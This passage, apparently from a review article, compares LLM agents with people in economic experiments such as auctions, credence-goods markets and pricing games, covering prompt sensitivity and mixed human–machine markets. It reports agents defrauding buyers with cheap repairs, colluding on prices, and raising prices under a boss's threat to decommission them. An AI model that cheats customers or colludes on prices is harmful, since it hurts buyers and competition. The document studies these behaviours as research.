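In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) compared 40 people from earlier experiments with 40 agents from each of three models. Each participant was the seller in 60 auctions and set a reserve price, below which the item would not sell. If it sold, the highest bidder paid the greater of the second-highest bid and the reserve price.

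People set higher reserve prices as the number of bidders increased, reaching nearly 40 with ten bidders. The models raised theirs between one and four bidders, then levelled off at 20 to 26. In theory, the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. Feng and colleagues describe two possible distributions of bidders' values, and the profits they report fit the lower one, for which the best reserve price is about 42. People were therefore wrong to respond to the number of bidders, but doing so brought them close to the best price when there were ten.

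The models still earned slightly more, at 33.00 to 34.54 per auction compared with 32.83 for people, probably more because they avoided extreme reserve prices than because they found the best one. The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23.25 for people and between 7.60 and 11.68 for the models, and some people set prices near 100, at which the item almost never sells.

### Honest and dishonest sellers

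A credence good is a service, such as a car repair, whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) directly compares GPT-5.1 with people from a 2011 experiment on such markets. In each of 16 rounds, four sellers set prices, and four buyers each choose a seller or stay out of the market. Half of the buyers' problems are big, and a seller can cheat a buyer who has one by providing a cheap treatment that solves only small problems. Under a rule called verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they received, so a seller can't provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

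These results are for markets where buyers can't recognise sellers from earlier rounds and the prompt gives GPT-5.1 no particular goal.

| Outcome | People, no rule | People, verifiability | GPT-5.1, no rule | GPT-5.1, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers per active seller | 1.54 | 1.63 | 3.03 | 3.37 |
| Big problems given the cheap treatment | 73% | 53% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Efficiency | 13% | 34% | 47% | 9% |

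Verifiability made human markets more honest and more efficient, but it made GPT-5.1's markets less efficient and no more honest. The direction of change is more informative than the efficiency levels, which aren't directly comparable because human sellers received 1.6 for a round without customers and GPT-5.1 sellers received nothing. Without verifiability, an average buyer and seller together earned 3.57 per round in human markets and 3.65 in GPT-5.1's, so a study of that condition alone could have reported a close match.

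GPT-5.1's buyers also clustered on the same seller much more than people did. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when given the same prices.

### Fifty runs are not fifty subjects

Running one model 50 times with the same prompt samples a single decision-maker repeatedly, unlike an experiment with 50 different people. More runs give a more precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt, but they don't add information about how people differ. When Feng and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, the decisions correlated at above 0.99.

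The bubble counts show how misleading a narrow confidence interval can be. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles in 20 of 20 markets (95% interval 83% to 100%), while Google's Gemma 3 produced none in 18 (0% to 19%). Each interval is reasonable for its own model, but neither measures how often AI traders in general, or people, produce bubbles. The six human markets give a much wider interval, from 36% to nearly 100%.

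For conclusions about language models in general, researchers need to count differences between models as well as between runs. If they test m models k times each, and treat the models as a random sample, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/m + σ²/(mk),

where τ is the standard deviation between models and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same model. Suppose τ is 0.3 on the collusion index and σ is 0.05. Fifty runs of one model seem to give a standard error of 0.007, but the true figure is 0.30 once differences between models count. Ten runs of each of five models would lower it to 0.13 for the same number of runs. Even then, the result would describe language models and not people.

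We also can't tell from a narrow interval around a matching average how many markets collude, which was the problem in the earlier Cournot example. In this invented example, the Nash price is 10, the joint-profit price is 20, and a market counts as collusive if its price is at least 18.

| Sample | Prices in ten markets | Mean | 95% interval for the mean | Collusive markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
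| People | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 14 | 10.3 to 17.7 | 4 |
| One model | 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 14, 15, 15, 15 | 14 | 13.4 to 14.6 | 0 |

Both samples average 0.40 on the collusion index, so a test of the means would find no difference. But the human markets include four cartels and the model's markets include none, so only the human sample would let a researcher study how cartels form or break up.

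### Attempts to add variation

The simplest remedy for low variation is a higher temperature, but it has had little effect in these experiments. Feng and colleagues found similar reserve prices and profits at temperatures from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 at all three temperatures that Saxena and colleagues tried. Temperature also adds randomness to each decision separately, so it can't reproduce lasting differences between people, such as a preference for high prices.

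Random choices can change the average path too. In one of the GPT-3.5 markets with positive feedback, a bubble stopped growing when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, although its written reasoning predicted a further rise. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise from the high temperature setting, so although human markets also turn, this one apparently did so by accident.

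Personas, descriptions of the character an agent should play, have also done little to increase variation. Feng and colleagues had already given each agent the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. Telling agents to seek risk raised their reserve prices, and telling them to avoid it left prices near the default, but prices remained tightly clustered in both cases. Combining differently instructed agents in proportions fitted to human choices, as Horton and colleagues did, would change both the spread and the average.

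The credence-goods results show why this may not be enough. GPT-5.1 sellers that Erlei and Meub told to care only about fairness gave the cheap treatment for 2% of big problems. A mixture of 73% default sellers and 27% fair ones would match the human rate of 73%, if each type behaved as it did on its own. But neither type became much more honest under verifiability, so the same mixture would stay at about 73%, while the human rate fell to 53%.

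Showing models examples of human play works better. Feng and colleagues gave each agent the first 30 rounds of one person's decisions and asked it to continue in the same way. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the agent's and the person's prices, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. This gap, which reflects both the level and the spread of prices, fell from 0.62 to 0.31. The variety of prices roughly doubled but remained below the human level. This method requires human data from the same task, so it can extend an experiment with people but can't replace one.

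Mixing models has produced the most variation between markets. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. If each model had instead traded in the same number of single-model markets, a third of those markets would have had bubbles, so mixing the models made bubbles more common as well as making the markets more varied.

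The average changed because some models adapt to the others. When the researchers put one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, the Gemini agent stopped forecasting 60 and began to predict what the others would do. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles grew and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend in such a market, but the bubbles grew more slowly. Ouyang and Sui found that prices in markets with two models were often between the prices each model produced alone, but some mixed markets were as mispriced as the worse model's own market.

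A mixture of models can therefore have a realistic spread but the wrong average. It can also match the human average only because of the proportions in which the models are mixed, as the mixed pool of pricing models did. In the bubble experiment, the six-model market varied far more than most single-model markets, but it produced bubbles about half the time, whereas five of the six human markets had bubbles.

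## How much results depend on the prompt, the memory and the model

Choosing a mixture of models or prompts to match people works only if each one behaves consistently. Experiments that change the set-up but not the game suggest that many don't. In Fish and colleagues' pricing market, a different prompt moved GPT-4 from about halfway between competition and full collusion to nearly full collusion. Later studies have varied how agents see the past, which other models they face and how the researcher lays out the instructions.

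### One pricing market, many set-ups

*How language model agents reshape price competition* starts from a close copy of the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used. Both sellers run on Gemini 3 Flash and receive the more collusive of the two prompts. In each of 300 periods, they see their own notes and a record of each of the previous 100 periods, including the rival's prices. In this control condition, the collusion index for price averaged 0.97 over the final 100 periods, and all five runs fell between 0.92 and 1.01.

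The researchers then changed parts of the set-up and ran each version five times. They counted a change as reliable only if all five runs ended below the control range.

| Set-up | Collusion index on price | Reliable drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.97 | |
| Seller picks from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 | No |
| Seller gives a probability for each listed price | 1.07 | No |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 | No |
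| History summarised | 0.53 | Yes |
| History summarised, rival's price hidden | 0.31 | Yes |
| The same, with probabilities for listed prices | 0.24 | Yes |
| The same, with a decision only every 50 periods | 0.14 | Yes |

Summarising the history was the only single change that reliably lowered prices. The summary has one row for each price the seller has charged, with its average sales and profit at that price and, if visible, the rival's average price. It leaves out the order of events, so a seller can't tell whether its rival responded to a price cut. The amount of history seems to matter less. Sellers who saw only the last five periods, listed one by one, and picked from the price list scored 1.13.

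Hiding the rival's price lowered the average by almost as much, but individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Together, the two changes lowered the index by 0.66, less than the sum of their separate effects (0.85), so they may partly work in the same way.

The sellers' notes don't fully explain the drop. In the control condition, 98% of notes discussed the rival strategically, such as how it might respond or how to avoid a price war. That share fell to 45% when the researchers hid the rival's price and to 82% when they summarised the history, yet average prices in those two conditions were nearly the same. The share of notes that discuss the rival is therefore a poor guide to the prices sellers will charge.

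Prices stayed above the Nash benchmark in every version. The lowest score, 0.14, is the least certain because each seller made only two decisions in the 100 periods used to calculate it.

The set-up mattered about as much when the products were identical. Gemini sellers scored about 0.85 when they were given the period-by-period record. They scored about 0.05 when they were given summaries, couldn't see rivals' prices and made a decision every 50 periods, although the prompt gave them the same goal. Pairs of students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, who also sold identical products, averaged 0.50 without communication. A researcher could conclude that Gemini colludes far more than people or far less, depending on the set-up.

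### The same persona as prose, bullets and a table

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording and layout of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A player earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. They ran every condition 30 times with GPT-5.2 and repeated the experiment with three other models.

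Their first test gave agents the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table with the same meaning. Against a program that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. That is the largest gap the payoffs allow, so the paragraph agents must have cooperated in almost every round and the table agents in almost none. Agents with the bulleted list earned 1.46 points less per round than those with the table, which corresponds to cooperating in 73% of rounds.

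The layout mattered more when two GPT-5.2 agents with the same persona format played each other. The bulleted list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points compared with the paragraph, so the rate was at least 76% with the paragraph and at most 24% with the list. The difference was only 27 points against the program, likely because the program ignores an occasional defection, whereas another agent may retaliate.

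The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A model that always makes the same choice would also be unaffected by the layout, so DeepSeek's result doesn't necessarily make it a better stand-in. The scoring could also have widened the gaps, because the program recorded a defection if it could not read an agent's answer after one retry. Agents would therefore seem less cooperative under a format that produced more unreadable answers.

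*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports that in the study's first release, a limit on answer length caused some models to return nothing, and the program silently filled in a fixed move. The filled-in moves contaminated results in all four games and invalidated one model's profile.

The corrected data also include a test of framing in a bluffing game. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original prompt and 65% to 67% under reworded ones, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59%. Testing only Claude Haiku would have suggested that the wording didn't matter.

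Ye and colleagues' other two tests changed the description of the game and the format of the history. Agents cooperated more when the instructions called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". Showing the same history as a table or a narrative, with or without added statistics, had little effect, with most changes in cooperation below 10 percentage points. The pricing results may differ because the summary in that market replaced the history and removed the order of events. The information in an agent's memory may therefore matter more than the format.

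Ye and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which features of the set-up are part of the claim. For example, a claim about cooperation under moral language can depend on that language. But if it also depends on whether the persona is written in bullet points, the result is about that implementation, not cooperation in general.

### Rivals that run on other models

An agent's set-up also includes the other sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* mixes four inexpensive models in four-seller logit markets: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and a small DeepSeek model. The table compares the profit index in each mixed market with the average index for the same models when each runs all four sellers.

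| Sellers | Mixed market | Average of single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |

Across all markets, mixing models made no significant difference (0.31 against 0.40). The individual results suggest that mixing can raise or lower collusion depending on the models, but this evidence is weaker because none of the seven differences remained significant in the study's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference in the market with one of each model is the best supported. It was almost the same in two batches of ten runs and remained significant after correction in a second test.

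Results from a small sample can be unstable. The Gemini–GPT markets averaged 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second, which was collected the next day under identical settings. The difference could be due to chance, since it was one of eleven such comparisons, or the provider could have changed a model overnight.

Much of the pattern seems to come from how the models price in the opening rounds. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, both well above the joint-profit price of 2.05. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed them. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and tended to stop falling at a higher level. GPT-5-nano kept adjusting its prices, and only 11 of the 100 markets that included it settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

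In the Gemini–DeepSeek markets, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek profited more from them. DeepSeek charged six cents less on average and scored 0.87 on profit, compared with Gemini's 0.59. Gemini seldom responded to being undercut once prices had settled. Using Gemini to stand in for one firm in such a market would make that firm look unusually passive.

As in the bubble experiment, a researcher can't calculate a mixed market's average from single-model markets.

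### What models may have memorised

Researchers have several explanations for why models and people behave differently. The most obvious is contamination, which occurs when the material used to test a model was also in its training data. In oligopoly games, a model that has memorized the textbook solution should play it more consistently than people do. A model that has memorized the results of published experiments should instead match the people in those experiments, and the match should disappear in an unfamiliar game.

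Little evidence suggests that models simply repeat published human results. Zheng and colleagues reran a prisoner's dilemma experiment published 20 years earlier with LLMs, and most of the models' cooperation rates were far from the human rates. Models are more plausibly influenced by memorised strategies, which could explain why the reasoning models in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment favoured tit-for-tat.

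Teo builds a broader theory on the textbook explanation. It separates a choice into the solution that standard theory prescribes and a deviation, δ:

- human choice = textbook solution + δ
- LLM choice = textbook solution

People can't fully work out most games, so they rely on shortcuts, and their choices depart from theory in regular ways. Teo predicts larger departures when people face an identifiable opponent than when they see only aggregate information about a group. A model can retrieve the solution to a well-known game without doing the calculation that people find hard. In an unfamiliar game, a model should also deviate from theory, but in a different pattern from people.

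Some of the evidence Teo collects fits this account. In beauty contests, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, models choose numbers closer to the equilibrium than people do. In ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, models with stronger reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution and away from human behaviour.

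A result from the prisoner's dilemma, one of the best-known games in economics, is a problem for the theory. When the game lasts one round, the textbook solution is to defect. In an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker, which Teo also lists, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from the textbook solution than people were.

Teo's baseline is whatever standard theory prescribes for the game, which doesn't have to be the one-round Nash price, so LLM markets that settle well above that price aren't necessarily another counterexample. In a repeated market with patient sellers, the joint-profit price can be an equilibrium, so an index of 0.97 may be compatible with the theory. But many lower prices can be equilibria too, and if all of them count as the textbook solution, almost any price would confirm the theory. To make it testable, a researcher would have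 to say before the experiment which equilibrium to expect from the model and why.

The choice of equilibrium must also stay the same when the prompt changes but the game doesn't. Hiding a rival's price changes what a seller knows, so the equilibrium might differ under standard theory. Putting a persona in bullets changes neither the payoffs nor the information, yet GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 76 points between formats, so it can't have been playing the same textbook solution in both.

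Some LLM prices are hard to defend as any kind of solution to the pricing game. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half its Nash profit. In their notes, they misapplied game theory terms, calling this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much that round.

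Teo's proposal is most convincing for models that reason at length in games with one well-known answer, but it is a poor general account of LLM markets. To test it on unfamiliar games, Teo suggests searching large public training datasets for a game's payoffs and names before giving the game to a model. That would help test any explanation based on memorisation, although a search that finds no exact match could still miss a similar game under another name.

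### Agreeableness, reasoning and stakes

Developers train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them too cooperative. If so, they should cooperate even when cooperating earns them less, and moral language should make them cooperate more. As this explanation predicts, GPT-3.5 usually cooperated whatever the incentives, and GPT-5.2 cooperated more when it was given moral language. But DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 almost always defected in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5.1 cheated nearly every buyer it could in Erlei and Meub's repair market.

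Training a model to be helpful could make it kind to the other player or loyal to the user. A loyal model should pursue the profit goal in the prompt, even at the expense of rivals or buyers. An explanation based on this training therefore predicts little unless it specifies which tendency will dominate. The most direct test would compare the same model before and after the training in the same game.

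Longer reasoning should bring models closer to theory when a game has a single solution, as it seems to in the ultimatum game. In a repeated market with many equilibria, it could help sellers see that high prices are profitable, or that a rival's high price is worth undercutting. The evidence is mixed. With reasoning on, GLM-5 set higher prices than people did in Hillenbrand and colleagues' pricing task.

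In one comparison from the set-up tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ran both sellers in a market for identical goods. Without reasoning, both sellers charged the maximum price in almost every period and shared the profit equally. With reasoning, the average price was slightly lower and one seller earned 96% of the profit. Each result comes from one run, and the sampling settings also differed, so this is only a hint that reasoning can disrupt collusion too. Neither study shows any sign that reasoning makes models more like people.

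The absence of real stakes is the hardest explanation to test, because paying a model gives it no real incentive. If the explanation is right, models should respond weakly to changes in payoffs, as GPT-3.5 did in the prisoner's dilemma. But when Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a monopolist, it found the most profitable price without payment. A stated goal can therefore be enough to make a model seek profit, at least when it has no rival.

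Stakes also can't explain why one model cooperates in almost every round and another in almost none, since neither has anything to gain or lose. They might still explain part of the average gap between models and people. Researchers could estimate how much by having people play the same game for hypothetical money. If unpaid people behaved like paid ones, the lack of payment probably wouldn't be what causes the gap.

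### Whether people respond to the same wording

People are sensitive to framing too. Engel and a co-author found that people cooperate less once they learn that they are competing in a market, and Hanaki and Masiliūnas found that reversing the scale on the screen made participants collude more. Ye and colleagues accept that every empirical method has such sensitivities but point out that other fields have standard ways to check for them. Social scientists, for example, repeat an analysis under many reasonable choices and report how often the conclusion holds.

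LLM agents could still stand in for human subjects despite their sensitivity to wording if the same wording changed the behavior of people and models in the same direction and by a similar amount. For example, people become less cooperative when told they are in a market, so a model that did the same would be reproducing a human treatment effect. Sensitivity to bullet points would be harmless only if people reacted to them in the same way.

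The most useful existing evidence comes from a one-round prisoner's dilemma that Dal Bó gave to people and Zheng and colleagues gave to models. Some players read that the game would last one round, and others read that it would continue with probability zero, which means the same thing. The second wording had almost no effect on people but roughly doubled the models' average cooperation rate. Only the models whose cooperation rate also barely changed passed this test. DeepSeek-R1 passed partly because it almost never cooperated in any version of the game.

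A fuller test needs four groups, with people and agents each split between two wordings. The researcher would estimate the effect of the wording on people and on agents, then compare the two effects. This takes more data than measuring either effect alone. With cooperation rates near 50%, about 200 independent first-round choices in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the two effects. The test would therefore need 400 choices from people, as well as 400 from agents, which would cost very little.

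## Markets that mix people and algorithms

A researcher who doubts that LLM agents can replace every subject in an experiment might still use them to replace some. *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels) presents free software that adds language models to laboratory sessions with people. Besides saving money, this can yield more independent observations per person. Subjects who meet in successive games influence each other, so in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), 60 people playing in pairs yielded only 10 independent observations. When each person played against a program with a fixed strategy instead, 32 people yielded 32 independent observations.

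Replacing some of the human subjects in a market with LLM agents risks changing how the remaining people behave, either because the agents play differently from people or because the people know they are playing against machines. Most of the evidence comes from pricing algorithms much simpler than an LLM.

### Prices with people, algorithms and both

In Werner's experiment, sellers offer identical products, have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The 60 simulated buyers pay at most 4. He uses 1 as the competitive price, and joint profit is highest at 4, so the collusion index is (price − 1)/3. People played three supergames with a continuation probability of 0.95 and met new opponents in each one. The algorithms learned to set prices by Q-learning against each other in simulations and stopped learning before they faced people.

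| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 | 0.99 |
| Three people | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 | 0.42 |

Three algorithms charged 2.26, which is clearly collusive relative to the competitive price. Groups of three people raised their average price from 1.57 in the first supergame to 2.40 in the third, so the algorithms colluded more than beginners but no more than people with some experience. Without the human groups, Werner could have shown only that the algorithms charged more than a theoretical benchmark, which people do too. The evidence that algorithms collude more than people is stronger for two sellers, because pairs of people still charged only 2.84 in the third supergame.

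The number effect was also larger among algorithms than among people. Going from two sellers to three lowered the price by 1.72 among algorithms and by 0.44 among people in their third supergame.

### How one algorithm affects the people around it

For the mixed markets, Werner used the best-performing algorithm from his simulations. It charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charges 1. This is a form of win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that people rarely use.

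Replacing one of two people with this algorithm had no significant effect on the average price, but changed how people played. In the last supergame, an estimated 61% of participants always cooperated with the algorithm and 10% always charged the competitive price. The other 29% charged 3 whenever the algorithm returned to 4, then charged 1 while it punished them. As a result, average prices rose and fell in alternate rounds, which did not happen in markets with two people.

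With two sellers, this undercutting earns less than cooperating. It earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, for a total of 210, while cooperating earns 120 per round, for a total of 240. Against two algorithms, undercutting earns 180 and then 20, for a total of 200, while cooperating earns 80 per round, for a total of 160. A program that is safe from exploitation in a two-firm market can therefore become exploitable when a second copy joins.

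When the algorithm replaced one of three people, the average price fell from 1.86 to 1.32, although the evidence for this drop is fairly weak (p = 0.07). Both people had to charge 4 in the same round to keep the algorithm's price at 4, and most pairs never managed it.

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found the opposite with a different algorithm. Three sellers chose between a high and a low price. The algorithm started high, then chose the high price with a probability equal to the share of its rivals who had just done so. This version of tit-for-tat made markets more collusive, even though the firm that used it earned less than its rivals. The algorithm still charges the high price half the time when only one of the two people cooperates, whereas Werner's algorithm returns to a price of 1. The two games differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the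 effect of replacing a person with an algorithm depends on the algorithm's strategy as well as on how cooperative it is with copies of itself.

### When people can choose the algorithm

In these experiments, the researchers decided which firms used an algorithm. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let 200 people choose whether to use one, while another 100 had no algorithm. The study used Werner's two-firm market and the same algorithm. Of the 200, one group could hand over pricing for a whole supergame, and another could get recommendations and override them. Everyone first played practice games against the algorithm.

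Between 45% and 86% of people adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the supergame. Adoption was higher when people could override the algorithm, and declined with experience in both groups.

| Option | Average price, first supergame | Average price, fifth supergame |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both firms delegated, they always charged 4, but in about half of the markets in the delegation group only one firm delegated. In 35% of these, the other firm used the same undercutting cycle as some of Werner's subjects. Over two rounds, the cycle costs the undercutter 30 and the delegating firm 210. Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to outperform the opponent, because the participants had practised against the algorithm and knew that cooperating with it was profitable.

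Markets where neither seller delegated were also more competitive than those in the group without an algorithm, even in the first supergame. One reason may be that people who refuse to delegate are already more competitive. Another may be that they often began a supergame by testing whether their rival was the algorithm, which could disrupt cooperation with a human rival. If the second explanation is right, telling subjects that some opponents may be machines could change how they treat the human ones.

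### A language model as the partner

*Playing Against the Machine* comes closest to replacing a subject with an LLM. In its experiment, 234 people played seven supergames of the prisoner's dilemma against either GPT-5.2 or another person, and knew which they were facing. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. The continuation probability was 0.80, above both thresholds for cooperation (0.35 and 0.65).

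| Partner | Chat | People | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single conversation before play raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, and talking before every round added less than one more point. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment between people, talking before every round added 11 points. The comparison isn't exact, because players in that experiment sometimes received a wrong signal of what their partner had done, which gave them more to discuss.

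A likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 already cooperates reliably, so further conversation adds little. It nearly always opened by cooperating. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in over 99% of cases without chat and in 82% to 95% with it. A researcher who paired people with GPT-5.2 to study how often sellers need to talk might therefore wrongly conclude that frequency doesn't matter to people.

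With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (p = 0.051). In the last three supergames, the gap was only 3 points and was not significant. Mutual cooperation was 14 points higher with GPT-5.2, partly because the model cooperated more than a person would. The price in a market experiment would also reflect both how people respond to the model and how the model behaves, so researchers should analyse the human sellers' choices separately.

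The 8-point gap may come from differences in location or chat time rather than from the partner. The sessions with GPT-5.2 and chat took place in Lancaster, and those with human pairs took place in Birmingham. The chat window was also open for 120 seconds with GPT-5.2 but only 40 seconds between people. The no-chat sessions were in Birmingham too, but a change of university is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect.

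The estimated strategies changed more than the cooperation rate did. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat accounted for 40% of people who faced another person and none of those who faced GPT-5.2 (p = 0.001). Unconditional cooperation was more common against GPT-5.2 (40% versus 15%), though this difference is less certain (p = 0.062). More than half of the people who faced GPT-5.2 still fit a strategy that responds to defection.

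The data also can't show how many of the unconditional cooperators would have retaliated if GPT-5.2 had defected, because only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection, compared with 29% of rounds with another person. A partner that never defects, like the Qwen agent in Gao and Raffo's experiment, would make it even harder to learn how people respond to defection.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished a partner's defection for 2.4 rounds on average, longer than people did, whose averages ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 rounds across the conditions. The partner's continued defection may explain the longer punishment, since GPT-5.2's choices in that condition mostly fit tit-for-tat, which keeps defecting for as long as the partner does.

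### What people expect from a machine

People may also change their behaviour before they see the machine act. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students each chose a number from 0 to 100 in groups of three. The player whose number was closest to two-thirds of the group's average won. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4% against students to 15% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to zero and four expected them to cooperate.

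Both models had chosen 50, so the students who chose zero had misjudged them. These students still won, because any number below 50 would have won. Some of the difference may also come from practice, since everyone played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session that began with the matching game against people, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer significant.

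Expectations can also make people less cooperative. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), an online experiment with 3,552 people, found less fairness, trust and cooperation when ChatGPT made the partner's decision. *Playing Against the Machine* found no such drop when people could chat with the AI. But it had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether chatting removed the drop or there was none to begin with.

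### If subjects are not told

According to *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people behave normally when they are unsure whether an AI is making the decisions. Keeping subjects unsure may therefore stop them from reacting to the label "AI", but it can't stop them from reacting to how the AI plays.

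Normann and Sternberg tested both effects without deceiving anyone. They told some groups whether an algorithm controlled one of the firms, and told others only that there was a 50% chance that one did. The table shows how often sellers, including the algorithm, chose the high price in rounds 6 to 19.

| What subjects knew | Three people | Two people, one algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Who was playing | 26% | 28% |
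| 50% chance of an algorithm | 19% | 34% |

The algorithm made the biggest difference when people weren't sure it was there. A session in which an algorithm secretly replaces a person may therefore not produce the same results as one with only people.

The estimates from this experiment are too imprecise to show whether knowing about the algorithm changes how people behave. Werner cites the experiment as evidence that it doesn't, because telling people had no significant effect. Over all rounds, the algorithm raised cooperation by about 14 points when people were unsure and by 3 when they knew. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −31 to +10 points, so knowing could have cancelled the algorithm's effect or made little difference.

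People who aren't told whether they are playing with an algorithm may also guess wrong. At the end of the experiment, people in all-human markets put the chance that an algorithm had taken part at 58%, while those who had played with one put it at 46%. Participants seem to have taken cooperation as a sign of a human player.

An LLM may be harder to hide than a pricing algorithm if subjects can chat. In *Playing Against the Machine*, GPT-5.2 wrote long messages about strategy, while the median message between people was two words long.

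A better test of LLM replacements would repeat Normann and Sternberg's four conditions with an LLM in place of tit-for-tat and compare only people's choices. It should also pay the LLM's profits to an inactive participant, as they and Werner did with their algorithms. Otherwise, people might undercut the LLM more readily because nobody loses money when they do. Recruiting and paying this participant would reduce the savings from using an LLM.

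## What these results mean for safety tests built on simulated markets

AI safety researchers also run markets of LLM agents, usually to learn about the agents rather than people. They build testbeds, which are simulated environments for studying how AI agents behave before or outside deployment, and look for signs of price-fixing. Many testbeds take their games and benchmarks from economics, so differences between models and people can still affect what the results mean.

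### Ten traders and a message from the boss

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market for an unnamed heavy metal with five buyers and five sellers, all LLM agents. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent can trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. A program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and ask. In the main condition, every agent runs on GPT-4.1, and sellers can send each other one message per round.

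The researchers ran ten sessions with seller chat and ten without. In another condition, they added a message from the chief executive, who tracked each seller's average trade price and threatened to "decommission" any agent without healthy margins. The last column of the table is estimated by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 |
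|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | $613 | About 79 |
| Chat | $90.52 | $451 | About 43 |
| Chat and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 | About 23 |

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the coordination in each seller's private plans from 1 to 4. Ratings were higher when sellers could chat, and very high from the start under pressure from the boss. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk.

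The plans support that conclusion better than the prices do. The 95% intervals for the average trade price overlap ($86.18 to $89.69 without chat, $88.06 to $92.87 with it). The $90 benchmark is also doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But any price between $80 and $100 clears the market, because all five sellers want to sell one lot and all five buyers want to buy one. A price of $96.26 is therefore good for sellers but compatible with perfect competition.

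Chat did not raise the sellers' earnings either. If they had sold every lot at $90, they would have earned $1,500 between them, more than three times what they earned with chat. Part of the price increase may be due to the boss's message rather than collusion. The message rewards a high average price instead of profit, which gives even a seller acting alone a reason to hold out for a few expensive trades.

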